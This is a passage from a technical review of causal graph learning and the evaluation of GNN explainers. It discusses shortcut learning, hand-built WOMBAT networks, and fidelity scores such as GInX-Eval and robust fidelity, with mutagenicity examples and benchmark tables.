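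In the diagram behind CAL, $Y$ is the network's prediction, whereas in Wu and colleagues' model it is the true label. Formally, then, CAL's adjustment concerns an effect on the network's output, as in the third view. It is connected to the causes of mutagenicity only because the loss uses true labels.

*A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression* (Yin, Qu and colleagues, 2025) criticizes CAL mainly for requiring the trivial part to have no predictive power. Molecular weight, for example, correlates strongly with toxicity without causing it. CAL can meet the requirement by moving everything predictive, including the shortcut, into the causal part. Its random combinations discourage this, so the result depends on the balance between the losses. Yin and colleagues instead reward the spurious part for predicting the outcome, so the causal part is less likely to absorb the shortcut.

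### What one dataset can't show

*Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (2022) introduces CIGA, which covers a case that DIR's model excludes. CIGA assumes that the process leading from $C$ to $Y$ doesn't depend on the environment, but it allows the label to influence the spurious part. For example, if a laboratory recorded only its mutagenic compounds as salts, the extra ion in the graph would be a consequence of the label, so it would carry information about $Y$ even after we knew $C$.

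CIGA needs another assumption to tell the two parts apart. As Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, point out, it works only if

$$H(S \mid Y) > H(C \mid Y)$$

where $H$ is entropy. Among graphs with the same label, the spurious part must vary more than the causal part. Spurious-Motif always meets this condition when $b$ is below 1, because every graph in a class has the same motif but not always the same base. On real data, nobody usually knows which part varies more.

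Chen and colleagues prove that some such assumption is unavoidable. Their example translates easily into molecules. Suppose two laboratories supply equal amounts of data, and we predict that a molecule is mutagenic whenever it contains a nitro group, or whenever it contains bromine. The error rates are:

| Cue | Laboratory 1 | Laboratory 2 | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro group | 20% | 20% | 20% |
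| Bromine | 10% | 30% | 20% |

Anyone who knows which laboratory tested each molecule can see that the nitro group is the stable cue, but in the pooled data the two cues look equally good. If we swapped the two rows, bromine would be the stable cue, but the pooled data would have the same distribution. An algorithm given only the pooled data must treat both cases alike, so it will be wrong in one of them however much data it has.

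Swapping parts between graphs, as DIR does, can't supply the missing information and may do harm. Chen and colleagues consider pooled data in which the causal cue is wrong 25% of the time and the spurious cue 15%. If the extractor starts with the better predictor, it selects the spurious part, and DIR then shuffles the causal parts among graphs with different labels. This makes the spurious cue look even better by comparison, because in the new data it is still wrong only 15% of the time, while the causal cue is wrong 50% of the time, no better than chance.

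Chen and colleagues therefore propose two conditions. The training environments must vary enough that every spurious part changes its relation to the label somewhere, while the causal part's relation stays the same. The same part must also be the stronger predictor in every environment. (Their formula requires only that the two strengths differ, which the example of the two laboratories already satisfies, but their explanation makes the stricter condition clear.)

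Their own method, GALA, first trains an assistant network that is prone to shortcuts. It separates the graphs the assistant classifies correctly from those it gets wrong, since the shortcut should fail more often in the second group. GALA then looks for the subgraph that graphs with the same label share across both groups. This works without recorded environments, but the two conditions still have to hold.

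Environment labels don't help either if all the environments contain the same bias. In the pneumonia example from the previous section, if every hospital in the training data treated asthma patients more aggressively, the link between asthma and survival would be stable, so a method that searches for stable links would keep it.

### Treating many atoms as one variable

All these methods treat $C$ as a single variable, although it may stand for dozens of atoms and bonds. *A Closer Look at the Application of Causal Inference in Graph Representation Learning* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this merging can violate two assumptions that causal inference depends on. The causal Markov assumption is that, given its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything it doesn't influence. The faithfulness assumption is that the data contain no other independencies.

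Suppose $a$ influences $c$, and $d$ influences $b$. If we merge $a$ with $b$ and $c$ with $d$, each merged variable contains a cause of the other. A standard causal diagram can't contain loops, so we must omit one of the two arrows. If a third merged variable also has causal links in both directions with these two, two variables may remain dependent even after we account for all the causes in the diagram, which violates the Markov assumption.

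Gao and colleagues write in their introduction that merging "inevitably" violates both assumptions, but their proposition claims this only "in certain cases", and they prove it with a counterexample. It is also unclear what it would mean for one atom in a molecule to cause another, so the result doesn't show how often molecular datasets have this problem. The concern is easier to see in biology, where Mesinovic and colleagues note that a causal relationship between two brain regions may break down into opposing effects among their subregions.

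Merging is safe if two conditions hold. A merged variable that directly causes the label must not contain both a cause and an effect of some other variable. Direct causes of the label must also not be merged with anything else. Checking these conditions requires some knowledge of the causal structure, which the methods are meant to discover. The alternative is to intervene on individual nodes and edges, which Gao and colleagues estimate would take several thousand interventions on CiteSeer, a network of 3,312 papers.

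Their experiments are good evidence that an intervention can work well when it treats $S$ as one variable, provided the split is right. The researchers built graphs with known causes, including artificial molecules made from 26 chemical motifs, and trained six types of network on them. Adding a spurious part that matched the label 90% of the time lowered accuracy. Replacing the whole spurious part with one fixed graph restored almost all of the lost accuracy. However, the researchers knew the correct split in advance.

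They then moved a growing share of the spurious part into the causal part, where the intervention didn't change it. Accuracy fell as the share grew, but less on graphs like those in Spurious-Motif than on the artificial molecules and citation networks. The simpler benchmark may therefore understate how much a wrong split hurts accuracy. The experiment supports the rule against mixing direct causes with other variables. It doesn't test the problem of loops, because leaving part of a shortcut in place would hurt accuracy even if both assumptions held.

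DIR's results in this study were mixed. With a 70% bias, it scored 49.0% on the artificial molecules, about the same as the 50.5% scored by GIN, a standard GNN. On a version of Spurious-Motif with molecular motifs, it scored 63.0% against GIN's 36.5%. All the methods scored considerably lower at a 90% bias.

Another experiment suggests that removing shortcuts from the training data isn't enough. Gao and colleagues trained networks on graphs that contained only causal parts, so there was no shortcut to learn. Accuracy still dropped sharply when the test graphs included spurious parts, because the networks had never learned to ignore them.

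### Correcting the explanation by hand

A person who recognises a shortcut can supply information that the data lack. In *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues, 2026), a method called XIGL shows an annotator explanations of the network's predictions. The annotator marks which nodes the network should use, and XIGL retrains the network with the loss

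$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{ce} + \lambda\,\frac{\sum_j (1-e_j)\,s_j^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. In the second, $s_j$ is the input gradient of node $j$, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in that node's features. The value $e_j$ is 1 if the annotator marked the node as relevant and 0 otherwise. The fraction is the share of the squared gradients that falls on nodes not marked as relevant.

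If a shortcut node has a gradient of 3 and five relevant nodes have a gradient of 1 each, the penalty is 9/14, or 0.64. Shrinking every gradient tenfold would leave it at 0.64, so making the network less sensitive to all nodes by the same factor doesn't lower the penalty.

Younesian and colleagues tested this on two datasets with shortcuts only in the training graphs. In ER-color, a motif determines which of two classes a graph belongs to, but a purple or cyan node also reveals the class. In CPatchMNIST, the graphs represent handwritten digits, and coloured patches reveal the digit. The table shows test accuracy when XIGL had corrections for every training graph.

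| Network | ER-color: without corrections | ER-color: with corrections | CPatchMNIST: without corrections | CPatchMNIST: with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 60.4% | 71.2% | 26.3% | 30.6% |
| GIN | 52.9% | 74.2% | 0.2% | 33.4% |
| GraphSAGE | 56.8% | 70.5% | 31.5% | 30.7% |
| GAT | 50.9% | 74.3% | 22.6% | 25.3% |

Corrections helped in seven of the eight cases. But on ER-color, the results with corrections had a standard deviation of about 18 to 21 points across five runs, so the method probably worked well in some runs and barely worked in others.

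Correcting every graph would take a lot of work, so XIGL can also choose which ones to show the annotator. One strategy picks graphs whose gradients are concentrated on a few nodes, because networks tend to learn simple shortcuts quickly and rely on them heavily. On ER-color, GCN reached an accuracy of 64.0% with this strategy, compared with 58.1% for randomly chosen graphs. For GIN, random choice was the best strategy on both datasets. For GraphSAGE on ER-color, choosing the graphs with the least certain predictions gave 73.2%, much better than either of the other strategies.

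The corrections came from the datasets' known answers, not from human annotators, so the experiments can't show whether people would spot the shortcuts. Younesian and colleagues argue that an annotator doesn't need to know the true cause, only which nodes are clearly irrelevant. This seems reasonable for a coloured patch on a digit, but a chemist may not know whether a bromine atom is irrelevant.

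They also warn that corrections may not help if the explanation fails to reflect the network's reasoning. This concern applies to XIGL because Agarwal and colleagues found that gradient explanations score poorly on faithfulness. A network could have a small gradient at a shortcut node and still depend on it, because gradients measure only the response to small changes. The higher accuracy on test graphs without the shortcut is therefore better evidence that XIGL reduced the network's reliance on the shortcut than a lower penalty would be.

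## Whether the planted motif is what the network used

XIGL's corrections came from the datasets' known answers. Most accuracy scores for explainers also compare explanations with a known answer, usually a planted motif. Such a score measures faithfulness only if the network used the motif. Training doesn't ensure that it did, because training rewards correct labels however the network arrives at them.

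If every BA-2Motifs graph has 25 nodes and a base without cycles, a graph with a planted five-node cycle has 25 edges and a graph with a planted house has 26. A network could then classify every graph correctly by counting edges, without recognising either shape, and every edge would matter equally. An explainer that highlighted the house would get a perfect score even though it was wrong about what the network used.

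The same answer key favours explainers that look for motifs, which is why MotifExplainer's perfect accuracy on this dataset was weak evidence.

### Four pitfalls

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer describe the general problem in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). Agarwal and colleagues address three of the pitfalls they identify: redundant explanations, trivial explanations and weak predictors.

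Redundancy arises when a graph contains more than one clue to its label. For example, nitro groups and amino groups are both accepted explanations for mutagenicity, and a molecule can contain both. If the network learned only about amino groups, an explainer that correctly highlights the amino group gets a lower score for leaving out the nitro group.

An explanation is trivial if a method can find it without examining the network. In BA-Shapes, every node of a house lies within two steps of every other, so returning the edges closest to the node being explained recovers much of the house. A weak predictor, such as a network that classifies 60% of molecules correctly, may have learned nothing about nitro groups, in which case an explainer deserves no credit for pointing to them.

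The fourth pitfall, bias attribution, arises when the network predicts a class by default, so no part of the graph explains the prediction. Saha and Bandyopadhyay's experiment with four planted shapes is an example. Wang and Shen (2022), in *GNNInterpreter*, suspect that their MUTAG network had the same problem. The graph they generated to represent the non-mutagenic class contained no distinctive pattern, yet the network classified it as non-mutagenic with a probability of 1.

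### The triangle inside the house

In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021), Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues measured how well the planted house accounts for predictions on BA-Shapes. They gave a trained three-layer network different parts of the graph around a node and calculated the entropy of its output, which is lower when the network is more confident.

| Part of the graph | Top nodes | Shoulder nodes | Bottom nodes |
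|---|---|---|---|
| House | 1.21 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Everything within the network's reach | 1.31 | 0.93 | 1.16 |
| The node alone | 1.25 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

The house is clearly the best of the three for bottom nodes. For top nodes it barely improves on the node alone, and for shoulder nodes, where the roof meets the walls, the full neighbourhood does slightly better than the house.

Himmelhuber and colleagues then tried smaller pieces of the house on the left shoulder nodes. The whole house gave the right class in nearly all cases, but so did the roof triangle alone and the square alone, with similarly low entropy. An explainer that returned only the triangle would have found a sufficient reason for the class, but it would have recovered only three of the six edges in the accepted answer.

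When GNNExplainer returned six edges for shoulder nodes, its average recall was 0.51. The explainer could have missed half of what the network used, or the network could have used only half of the house motif. Six edges is a generous setting, because the experimenter chose it knowing the motif's size.

These doubts are hard to see in the usual metric, AUROC. GNNExplainer's AUROC for shoulder nodes was 0.98, because most edges lie far outside the house and are easy to rank below the edges in it. The area under its precision–recall curve, which doesn't count correctly rejected edges, was 0.51.

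Himmelhuber and colleagues propose searching for the subgraph on which a particular network's prediction has the lowest entropy and using it as the answer. This at least ties the answer to the network. But the search feeds the network small, isolated subgraphs that are out of distribution, and its confidence on them may be a poor guide to how it handles whole graphs.

### A network that learned part of the pattern

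Wang and Shen found that a network had learned less than its accuracy suggested. The network had to identify which of four motifs, if any, a graph of coloured nodes contained, and it was right on 99.6% of test graphs. One of the motifs was House-X, a house with both diagonals drawn in its square. The graph GNNInterpreter generated to represent this class was not a House-X, but the network gave it a probability of 1 of belonging to the class.

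From this graph, Wang and Shen guessed that the network checks only how many neighbours certain nodes have and what colours they are. They drew eight false motifs that would pass such a check, then attached each one, and the real House-X, to the same 5,000 base graphs.

The network classified the real motif as House-X in 4,990 graphs. It also classified each false motif as House-X in 2,749 to 4,403 graphs, or 66% overall. An explainer that highlighted the complete House-X would have matched the ground-truth explanation but overstated what the network uses. The guess about neighbours doesn't fully explain these results either, since a network that used nothing else should have classified the false motifs as House-X as often as the real one.

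### Better answer keys

One reply is to design the benchmark more carefully. Agarwal and colleagues designed ShapeGGen, a generator in their GraphXAI library, to avoid redundant explanations, trivial explanations and weak predictors. It links many small graphs, each with a motif, into one large graph. In the standard version, a node's label depends on whether its immediate neighbourhood touches one motif or two.

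An explanation's score is its overlap with the correct answer, divided by everything that either contains. If an explainer selects four nodes and two of them belong to a five-node house, the score is 2/7, or 0.29. When a graph has several valid answers, the explanation is scored against the one it matches best, which is fairer to an explainer that finds one of two nitro groups. On the standard dataset, SubgraphX scored 0.324, PGExplainer 0.194, randomly chosen nodes 0.148 and GNNExplainer 0.102.

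Agarwal and colleagues also report that explainers fail on large planted motifs. The average unfaithfulness of eight explainers was 0.75 when the motif was a house and about 60% lower when it was a triangle. Unfaithfulness compares the network's output before and after masking everything except the explainer's top 25%, so it doesn't measure how much of the motif the explainer recovered. A fixed cut-off may also retain less of what the network uses when the motif is larger. The two datasets also differed in how strongly the node features separated the classes.

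Those features are a weakness of the generator. In the standard dataset, 4 of each node's 11 features correlate with its label, so a network can partly predict the label without using the houses. ShapeGGen records the informative features as a separate ground-truth explanation, but an explainer that returns nodes would still score lower if the network relied on features instead of motifs.

Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022), in *BAGEL*, connect nodes that the network misclassifies to training nodes of the correct class, then retrain the network. If it now classifies a node correctly, they expect the explainer to find the added edges. The changed prediction is better evidence that the network used what was planted than the mere presence of a house motif is. But retraining can alter the network in other ways, and a few of the added edges may be enough to change the prediction.

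B-XAIC (2025), by Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, uses 50,000 real molecules. Known substructures define the labels in its seven tasks, which avoids the disagreement over what makes a molecule in MUTAG mutagenic. It also includes molecules without the relevant substructure, where no atom should stand out. In *WOMBAT* (2026), Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, including Danel and Rymarczyk, object that B-XAIC still uses trained networks, so a bad explanation could come from the explainer or from a network that learned a shortcut.

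### Networks built by hand

WOMBAT avoids the ambiguity by not training the networks. Matuszek and colleagues set the weights by hand in 14 networks, each of which recognises one molecular pattern. The message from atom $i$ to atom $j$ is

$$m_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i^\top W_{\text{from}}) \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_j^\top W_{\text{to}}) \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(e_{ij}^\top W_e)$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ describe the atoms, $e_{ij}$ describes the bond, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Because the three factors multiply, a message gets through only if the sender, the receiver and the bond all fit the rule. Each atom adds up its messages, and a negative bias can then set a minimum. With a bias of −3, for example, an atom needs at least four matching neighbours.

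Pattern 12 is the aldehyde group, a carbon with one hydrogen, a double bond to oxygen and a single bond to another atom. Its network needs only one layer. The first entry of a carbon's new vector records the double bond to oxygen, and the second records the single bond. The aldehyde carbon in acetaldehyde gets (1, 1), whereas the carbon of a formyl anion, which lacks the single bond, gets (1, 0).

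The readout then looks for an atom whose entries are all positive. Matuszek and colleagues tried two versions:

$$r_1 = \max_i \prod_j x_{ij}, \qquad r_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(1 - \prod_i \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - \prod_j x_{ij}\big)\Big)$$

In acetaldehyde, the product for the aldehyde carbon is 1, so both readouts give 1. For other patterns, only the first readout can exceed 1.

Matuszek and colleagues tested each network on molecules that contain its pattern and on more than five million that don't, many chosen because they closely resemble the pattern. They found no errors. None of the 14 patterns contains a ring, because standard message passing can't recognise specific rings in general, so WOMBAT can't test how explainers treat the carbon rings in MUTAG.

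### Which explainers failed

The table gives the average AUROC over the 14 networks. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Saliency uses the size of the gradient at each atom, and Input × Gradient multiplies the gradient by the input. Shapley value sampling estimates each atom's Shapley value.

| Explainer | Readout $r_1$ | Readout $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 |
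| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| Saliency | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |

The averages are less reliable for SubgraphX and Shapley value sampling, which were too slow to run on more than 100 molecules with each pattern. The other explainers were run on up to 10,000.

The results of Saliency and Input × Gradient depend entirely on the readout. With $r_1$, the maximum passes the gradient to one atom, so if a molecule has two copies of the pattern, both methods highlight only one copy. The answer key includes every copy, so this counts as an error even though one copy is enough for the prediction. With $r_2$, the output has reached its ceiling, so the computed gradient is zero and both methods return only zeros.

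Integrated Gradients avoids the ceiling by scaling the whole input up from zero and adding the gradients along the way:

$$IG_i = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\alpha x)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

With $r_2$, it ranked all pattern atoms above all other atoms in every molecule tested for 11 of the 14 patterns. It made mistakes on 39 of 7,660 molecules for Pattern 1, 173 of 1,137 for Pattern 4 and 2 of 31 for Pattern 5.

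Matuszek and colleagues traced one of the Pattern 4 mistakes through the network. The pattern includes a nitrogen attached to three carbons, but in this molecule the nitrogen also has a fourth carbon outside the pattern. The network has separate routes for nitrogens with three and four carbon neighbours, so it detects the pattern with or without the extra carbon. The route for four starts with the count $\mathrm{ReLU}(4\alpha^3 - 3)$, because the sender, receiver and bond are each scaled by $\alpha$. This count stays at zero until $\alpha$ reaches about 0.91, and then all four carbons raise it. The extra carbon therefore gets a spike in gradient near $\alpha = 0.98$, large enough to rank it above two atoms of the pattern. The spike comes from a scaled-down input that the network would never receive in use.

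PGExplainer failed for a different reason. It scores each bond from the final vectors of the two atoms the bond joins, but these networks collect their evidence at very few atoms and leave most final vectors at zero. A bond inside the pattern and a bond far away can therefore give PGExplainer identical inputs, in which case it scores them the same however it is trained.

PGExplainer did well only on Pattern 12, where it learned a shortcut although the network had learned none. The network required both the double bond to oxygen and the single bond, while PGExplainer highlighted any edge touching a carbon with the double bond. The two rules nearly always agree, but they differ on formyl anions, which PGExplainer wrongly highlighted.

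GNNExplainer also scored at chance on every pattern except Pattern 12. Matuszek and colleagues tried 50,000 combinations of settings on a single molecule containing Pattern 14, one of the simplest, and none worked. Their paper doesn't identify a cause. At least for rules that count neighbours, the cause may be where the search starts. If the edge weights begin near 0.5, four matching neighbours contribute a total of 2, and a bias of −3 reduces the output to zero. Small changes to the weights leave it at zero, so gradient descent has no slope to follow.

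Almost every explainer passed the test on molecules without the pattern, where no atom should stand out. PGExplainer failed once in 140,000 molecules. Passing is weak evidence for PGExplainer and GNNExplainer, because an explanation that highlights no atoms always passes.

### Same predictions, different explanations

Matuszek and colleagues also built three alternative networks for Pattern 12 and checked each on a million molecules. All three recognise the same aldehyde group as the original. PGExplainer's explanations were always perfect for the network whose final layer marks only the aldehyde carbon, but only 5% were perfect for another, whose final layer moves that mark to the neighbouring atoms.

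The last alternative adds layers that repeatedly pass along information from neighbouring atoms without changing the decision. Integrated Gradients was perfect on all 9,999 molecules with the original network, but on 7.6% with this one. Whether this is a failure depends on what it means for a network to use an atom. The added layers do process the neighbours, so a reader interested in every step of the computation might want to see them. Matuszek and colleagues count only the atoms that the decision requires, which are also the atoms most users of a subgraph explanation want to identify.

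### From hand-built to trained networks

A failure on WOMBAT shows that an explainer can be wrong about a network even when the rule is known, but not how often this happens with trained networks. Matuszek and colleagues warn against using the benchmark to rank explainers. PGExplainer may do better on a trained network, where there is no obvious reason for most of the final vectors to be zero. GNNExplainer may also benefit if the output changes more gradually than it does in these networks.

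Good results are just as hard to generalize to other networks. Matuszek and colleagues used a standard type of layer to build another network, which detects whether a molecule contains both a fluorine atom and a carbon–oxygen double bond. Integrated Gradients scored only 0.708 on it, while GNNExplainer rose to the same score. Saliency explained 3 of 9,999 molecules perfectly, and the other explainers explained none perfectly. Part of the cause is that this network happens to represent oxygen as a vector of zeros. Integrated Gradients starts from zero, so it cannot distinguish an oxygen atom from a missing one.

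WOMBAT tests seven explainers, but not MotifExplainer or causal methods such as CF². It can't test self-explaining networks like DIR in their usual form, because training sets the weights that produce their explanations. The tested explainers' scores changed greatly between one hand-built design and another, so a high score on either is weak evidence that an explainer would be accurate on a trained network. A direct test would need a trained network whose mechanism researchers had established without an explainer, and none of these benchmarks provides one.

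## What a fidelity score measures when edges are removed

Most real datasets have no planted motif to check an explanation against, so researchers use fidelity scores, which don't require one. But deleting part of a graph often produces an out-of-distribution input, and the network's output on such an input may mean little. Most explainer papers have ignored this problem. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* lists 16 earlier papers that measure sufficiency, only two of which account for out-of-distribution inputs.

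### Five bonds out of thirty

Molecules in MUTAG have about 30 bonds on average. Suppose a network gives one of them a 0.92 probability of being mutagenic, and an explainer returns five bonds scattered across it. Deleting those bonds lowers the probability to 0.35, which gives a Fidelity+ of 0.57. The probability may have dropped because the network relied on those bonds. But deleting them may also have opened a ring and split the molecule into several pieces, and the drop may have occurred because the resulting graph is unlike those in the training data.

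A rough check is to delete five random bonds instead. If the output then falls to 0.40, the explainer's choice of bonds can account for only 0.05 of the original drop.

The sufficiency test changes the input even more, because the network receives five bonds instead of 30. In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) plotted a network's embeddings of MUTAG molecules and found that explanations of toxic molecules lay closer to the non-toxic molecules than to the toxic ones. An explainer that correctly returned a toxic fragment could therefore get a poor score.

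Three rankings of the edges were also scored: a random one, the accepted answer, and its exact inverse, which ranks the edges outside the answer highest. The inverse got the best sufficiency score on a set of handwritten zeros and ones, and the random ranking got the best on BA-2Motifs. Either the unfamiliar inputs created by removing edges distorted the scores, or the networks hadn't used the accepted answer. Fidelity scores can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

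*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* removes this ambiguity by constructing an example in which the classifier's rule is known exactly. The classifier assigns a graph to class 1 if the graph contains a particular cycle through all its nodes and has enough edges overall. The paper treats the cycle as the right explanation, since nearly all graphs have enough edges. Removing the cycle changes the prediction, as it should. But the cycle alone has too few edges, so the classifier assigns it to class 0, and the explanation fails the sufficiency test completely.

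The paper states that a large random set of edges can get a better combined score than the cycle, but under its own definitions the two seem to tie. Random selection almost always splits the cycle between the selected edges and the remaining ones, so the prediction changes in both tests, as it does for the true explanation. Even a tie is a problem, because the score is supposed to separate good explanations from random ones.

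### Whole fragments and scattered bonds

Motif-based explanations may be less affected by unfamiliar inputs in the sufficiency test, because a benzene ring by itself is a real molecule, while five scattered bonds are just five pairs of atoms. MotifExplainer's good sufficiency scores may therefore be partly due to more familiar inputs rather than a better choice of atoms.

In the necessity test, the effect of removing a fragment depends on where it sits in the molecule. Cutting the nitro group off nitrobenzene leaves an intact ring, but cutting a ring out of the middle of a larger molecule leaves disconnected pieces. These may look less like a real molecule than a molecule with a few bonds missing does.

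Researchers have tested only parts of this argument. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* used an auto-encoder to compress each BA-2Motifs graph to two numbers. In this encoding, the planted motifs alone and the graphs without them both lay clearly apart from the original graphs. Even a complete motif can therefore be out of distribution, because it is much smaller than a whole graph.

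Amara and colleagues compared hard deletion, which takes edges out of the graph, with soft deletion, which sets their weights to zero. The top three explainers by sufficiency score differed between the two methods on five of six datasets. Hard deletion may penalise disconnected explanations, since messages can't pass between the pieces, but the experiment couldn't separate this effect from the out-of-distribution problem. Neither paper compared whole fragments with equal numbers of scattered bonds, so we don't know whether fragments have an advantage or how large it is.

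### GInX-Eval: fine-tune the network on damaged graphs

GInX-Eval makes the damaged graphs familiar by training the network on them. It builds on ROAR (remove and retrain), a method for image classifiers. The explainer first ranks the edges of every graph in the dataset. GInX-Eval then deletes the top 10% from both the training and the test graphs, fine-tunes the network on the new training graphs and measures its accuracy on the new test graphs. It repeats this with larger fractions $t$, up to 90%. The score is the error rate:

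$$\text{GInX}(t) = 1 - \text{TestAcc}(t)$$

A high score means that the network can't recover the label from what is left, so the deleted edges must have been informative. A second score, EdgeRank, rewards explainers that put the most informative edges first:

$$\text{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t=0,\,0.1,\dots,\,0.8} (1-t)\,\big(\text{GInX}(t+0.1) - \text{GInX}(t)\big)$$

A rise of 0.30 in the error rate adds 0.30 to EdgeRank if it happens as the first 10% of the edges are removed. The same rise adds only 0.15 if it happens as the share of edges removed goes from 50% to 60%.

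Amara and colleagues checked the procedure on 2,000 synthetic graphs with planted houses or grids. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell whichever edges they deleted, even those outside the planted motifs. With fine-tuning, accuracy fell sharply after they deleted the first 10% of edges, starting with the motifs, and fell after 20% when they deleted edges at random. Deleting edges outside the motifs didn't lower it at all. This is good evidence that fine-tuning removes much of the out-of-distribution effect.

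On most of the other datasets, however, GInX-Eval barely distinguished the correct edges from random ones. The exception was Benzene, where the task is to detect a benzene ring. Amara and colleagues suggest that the difference was small elsewhere because random deletion removes some of the important edges and because edges carry overlapping information. On MUTAG, the network still reached about 85% accuracy with half of the molecules' edges removed at random, compared with about 91% on intact molecules.

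The size of the deletions may be another reason. The accepted answer covers only 3.9% of the edges in MUTAG, but the smallest deletion removes 10%, so most of the deleted edges are outside the answer. Amara and colleagues warn that once the edges with nonzero weights run out, the test no longer evaluates the explainer. Yet on every dataset with a known answer, the threshold they choose for comparing explainers is larger than the answer.

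At these thresholds, gradient-based methods and Occlusion, which removes one part of the graph at a time, scored lowest on every dataset except Benzene. GNNExplainer, PGMExplainer, and two methods that learn from the whole dataset, GSAT and D4Explainer, scored much higher, but only about as high as random edges. The paper is inconsistent about PGExplainer and RCExplainer, describing them as no better than random in one place and as performing well in another.

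This ranking is almost the opposite of WOMBAT's main results, where Integrated Gradients was nearly perfect and GNNExplainer was at chance. The two evaluations used different networks and also measured different quantities. WOMBAT checks which atoms a fixed network depends on, while GInX-Eval measures how well a fine-tuned network performs without certain edges.

Fine-tuning can therefore give a faithful explanation a bad score. Suppose a network relies on bromine to predict mutagenicity, although the mutagenic molecules in its training set also contain nitro groups. An explainer correctly highlights the bromine, and GInX-Eval deletes its bonds. During fine-tuning the network learns to use the nitro groups instead, so its accuracy hardly falls and the bromine looks unimportant.

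Fine-tuning can also leak information, because the pattern of deletions may reveal the class. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) repeats this objection from earlier work on ROAR. If an explainer always cuts the nitrogen–oxygen bonds in mutagenic molecules, it leaves nitrogens with no oxygens or hydrogens attached, and the network can learn to treat these as a sign of mutagenicity. A good explanation would then get a low score because the explainer cuts the same bonds every time.

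### Robust fidelity: delete a little at a time

The method in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* leaves the network unchanged and makes the deletions smaller. Let $E_\alpha(\cdot)$ be a random sample that includes each edge with probability $\alpha$, independently of the others. With $G$ for the graph, $S$ for the explanation and $y$ for the class, the two scores are:

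$$\text{Fid}^+_{\alpha_1} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(G)_y - f\big(G \setminus E_{\alpha_1}(S)\big)_y\big]$$

$$\text{Fid}^-_{\alpha_2} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(G)_y - f\big(S \cup E_{\alpha_2}(G \setminus S)\big)_y\big]$$

Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ gives the ordinary scores. The paper recommends $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$, and averages over 50 random samples per graph. With these values, for a five-bond explanation in a 30-bond molecule, on average the necessity test deletes half a bond instead of five, and the sufficiency test keeps 27.5 bonds instead of five.

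Suppose deleting any five bonds at once lowers the output from 0.92 to 0.30 because the network doesn't work properly on such a damaged molecule. Ordinary Fidelity+ is then 0.62 for every five-bond explanation. The next table shows how smaller deletions can distinguish an important set of bonds from an unimportant one.

| Bonds deleted | Probability | Output, important set | Output, unimportant set |
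|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| One | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Two or more | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The average output is 0.72 for the important set and just under 0.92 for the unimportant one, so the robust scores are 0.20 and 0.005.

The paper illustrates the same effect with one real graph from each of two datasets, comparing the accepted answer with a rival explanation that differs from it by ten edges:

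| Dataset and explanation | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Robust Fidelity+ | Robust Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs, accepted | −0.012 | −0.036 | 0.169 | 0.002 |
| BA-2Motifs, rival | −0.010 | −0.052 | 0.009 | 0.103 |
| MUTAG, accepted | 0.619 | 0.627 | 0.092 | 0.303 |
| MUTAG, rival | 0.697 | −0.030 | 0.056 | 0.352 |

In both graphs, the rival does better than the accepted answer on the ordinary scores but worse on the robust scores. The reversal is convincing for BA-2Motifs, where the robust scores differ a lot. On MUTAG, the robust scores are close, and the accepted answer does poorly on the sufficiency test under either version of the score.

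In a broader test, the researchers damaged the accepted explanations by removing some edges and adding others, then checked whether the scores worsened as the damage increased. With a perfect measure, the rank correlation between damage and score would be −1 for necessity and +1 for sufficiency. For a GCN on MUTAG, the ordinary scores had correlations of −0.19 and −0.28, while the robust scores had −1.00 and 1.00. For a GIN on the same dataset, the ordinary scores were close to ideal, at −1.00 and 0.89, so the severity of the problem depends on the network. On Tree-Grid with a GIN, both the ordinary and robust scores ranked the explanations in almost exactly the wrong order.

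These correlations assume that the networks used the accepted answers, which the paper considers safe because the networks are accurate. The previous section gave several reasons to doubt this, and the GCN on MUTAG classified only 81% of test molecules correctly. It may not have relied on nitro and amino groups as much as the paper assumes. In that case, the rival explanation might have deserved its higher ordinary score, and agreement with the accepted answers would be a flaw in the robust scores.

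Small deletions also miss redundant reasons for a prediction. In the earlier example of a molecule with two nitro groups, the output is 0.92 with both groups, 0.90 with either one and 0.10 with neither. If losing either of its nitrogen–oxygen bonds disables a group, and the explanation consists of all four such bonds, ordinary Fidelity+ is 0.82. With $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, the chance of disabling both groups is under 4%, and the robust score is 0.04. Raising $\alpha_1$ would increase the score but also bring back the unfamiliar inputs. On Tree-Cycles, a dataset of cycles attached to a tree, the correlation for necessity already had the wrong sign when $\alpha_1$ exceeded 0.2.

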